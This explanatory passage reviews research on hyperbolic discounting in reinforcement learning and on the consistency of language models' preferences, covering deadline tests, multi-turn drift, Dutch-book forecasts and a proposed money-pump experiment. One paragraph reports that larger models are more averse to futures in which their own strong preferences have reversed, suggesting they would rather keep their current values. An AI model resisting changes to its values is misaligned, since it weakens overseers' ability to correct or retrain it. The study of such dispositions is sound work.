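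Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, showed how a system can learn to discount hyperbolically using standard learning methods. A hyperbolic discount function is an average of exponential ones. Averaging γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1, for example, gives 1/(1 + t). A system can therefore learn values for several discount factors at once and combine them. Learning over several horizons also often improved a strong existing system, with or without hyperbolic discounting.

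*Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework* (2021) built hyperbolic discounting into the learning rule. The system outperformed standard reinforcement learning in simulations, but its performance depended on the design of the rewards and punishments.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extended the theory to a wider range of discount functions in continuous time. One difficulty is that the total value of future rewards may be infinite. A reward of 1 at every step has a finite total value under exponential discounting, but with D(t) = 1/(1 + t) the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The paper also gives a method researchers could use to infer an agent's discount function from its decisions instead of a questionnaire.

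A system trained to discount hyperbolically can still reverse its preferences. If it measures delay from the current step each time it acts, its discounting is time inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, even if it scored highly in training.

The discount factor used in training also needn't match a system's preferences about money. It applies to steps in the training task, such as moves in a game. A system trained to discount rewards by 1% per move may have no preference between $100 today and $110 next week.

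### From answers to actions

Stated preferences are an imperfect guide to what language models do. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. Even the largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60% of the time. These questions were still hypothetical, so they did not test how the models would act.

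Mazeika and colleagues also had models rank possible futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of strong preferences. This suggests that larger models would rather keep their current values, but it doesn't show that they would act to protect those values or that their preferences are stable.

In another test, models had to take a deadline into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. This is evidence that they can apply a deadline, but it doesn't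 show how they discount payments that would all arrive before it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that are coherent in single exchanges but drift from their commitments over many. A questionnaire can't detect this drift, which could lead to losses even if a model's stated preferences fitted a utility function perfectly.

No published study appears to have run a money pump on a language model's preferences, over dated rewards or anything else. The closest is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which looked for inconsistencies in models' probability forecasts. For example, a model that gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 45% chance that it won't would be certain to lose money if it bet at those odds. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. Betting against its forecasts would have earned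 an average of about 0.2% of the total stake, and at least 1% on only six occasions. These losses come from inconsistent beliefs, so they don't show whether the model has cyclic or changing preferences.

A direct test could give a model contracts for payments on three dates and let it trade them over many rounds. The experimenter would first look for a cycle in its choices, then publish a list of offers like Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's, with the cheapest contract first. To test for reversals, the experimenter would move the stated current date forward between offers and keep the payment dates fixed. Running the test with and without access to past trades would also show whether the model avoids exploitation by refusing anything worse than what it has already turned down.
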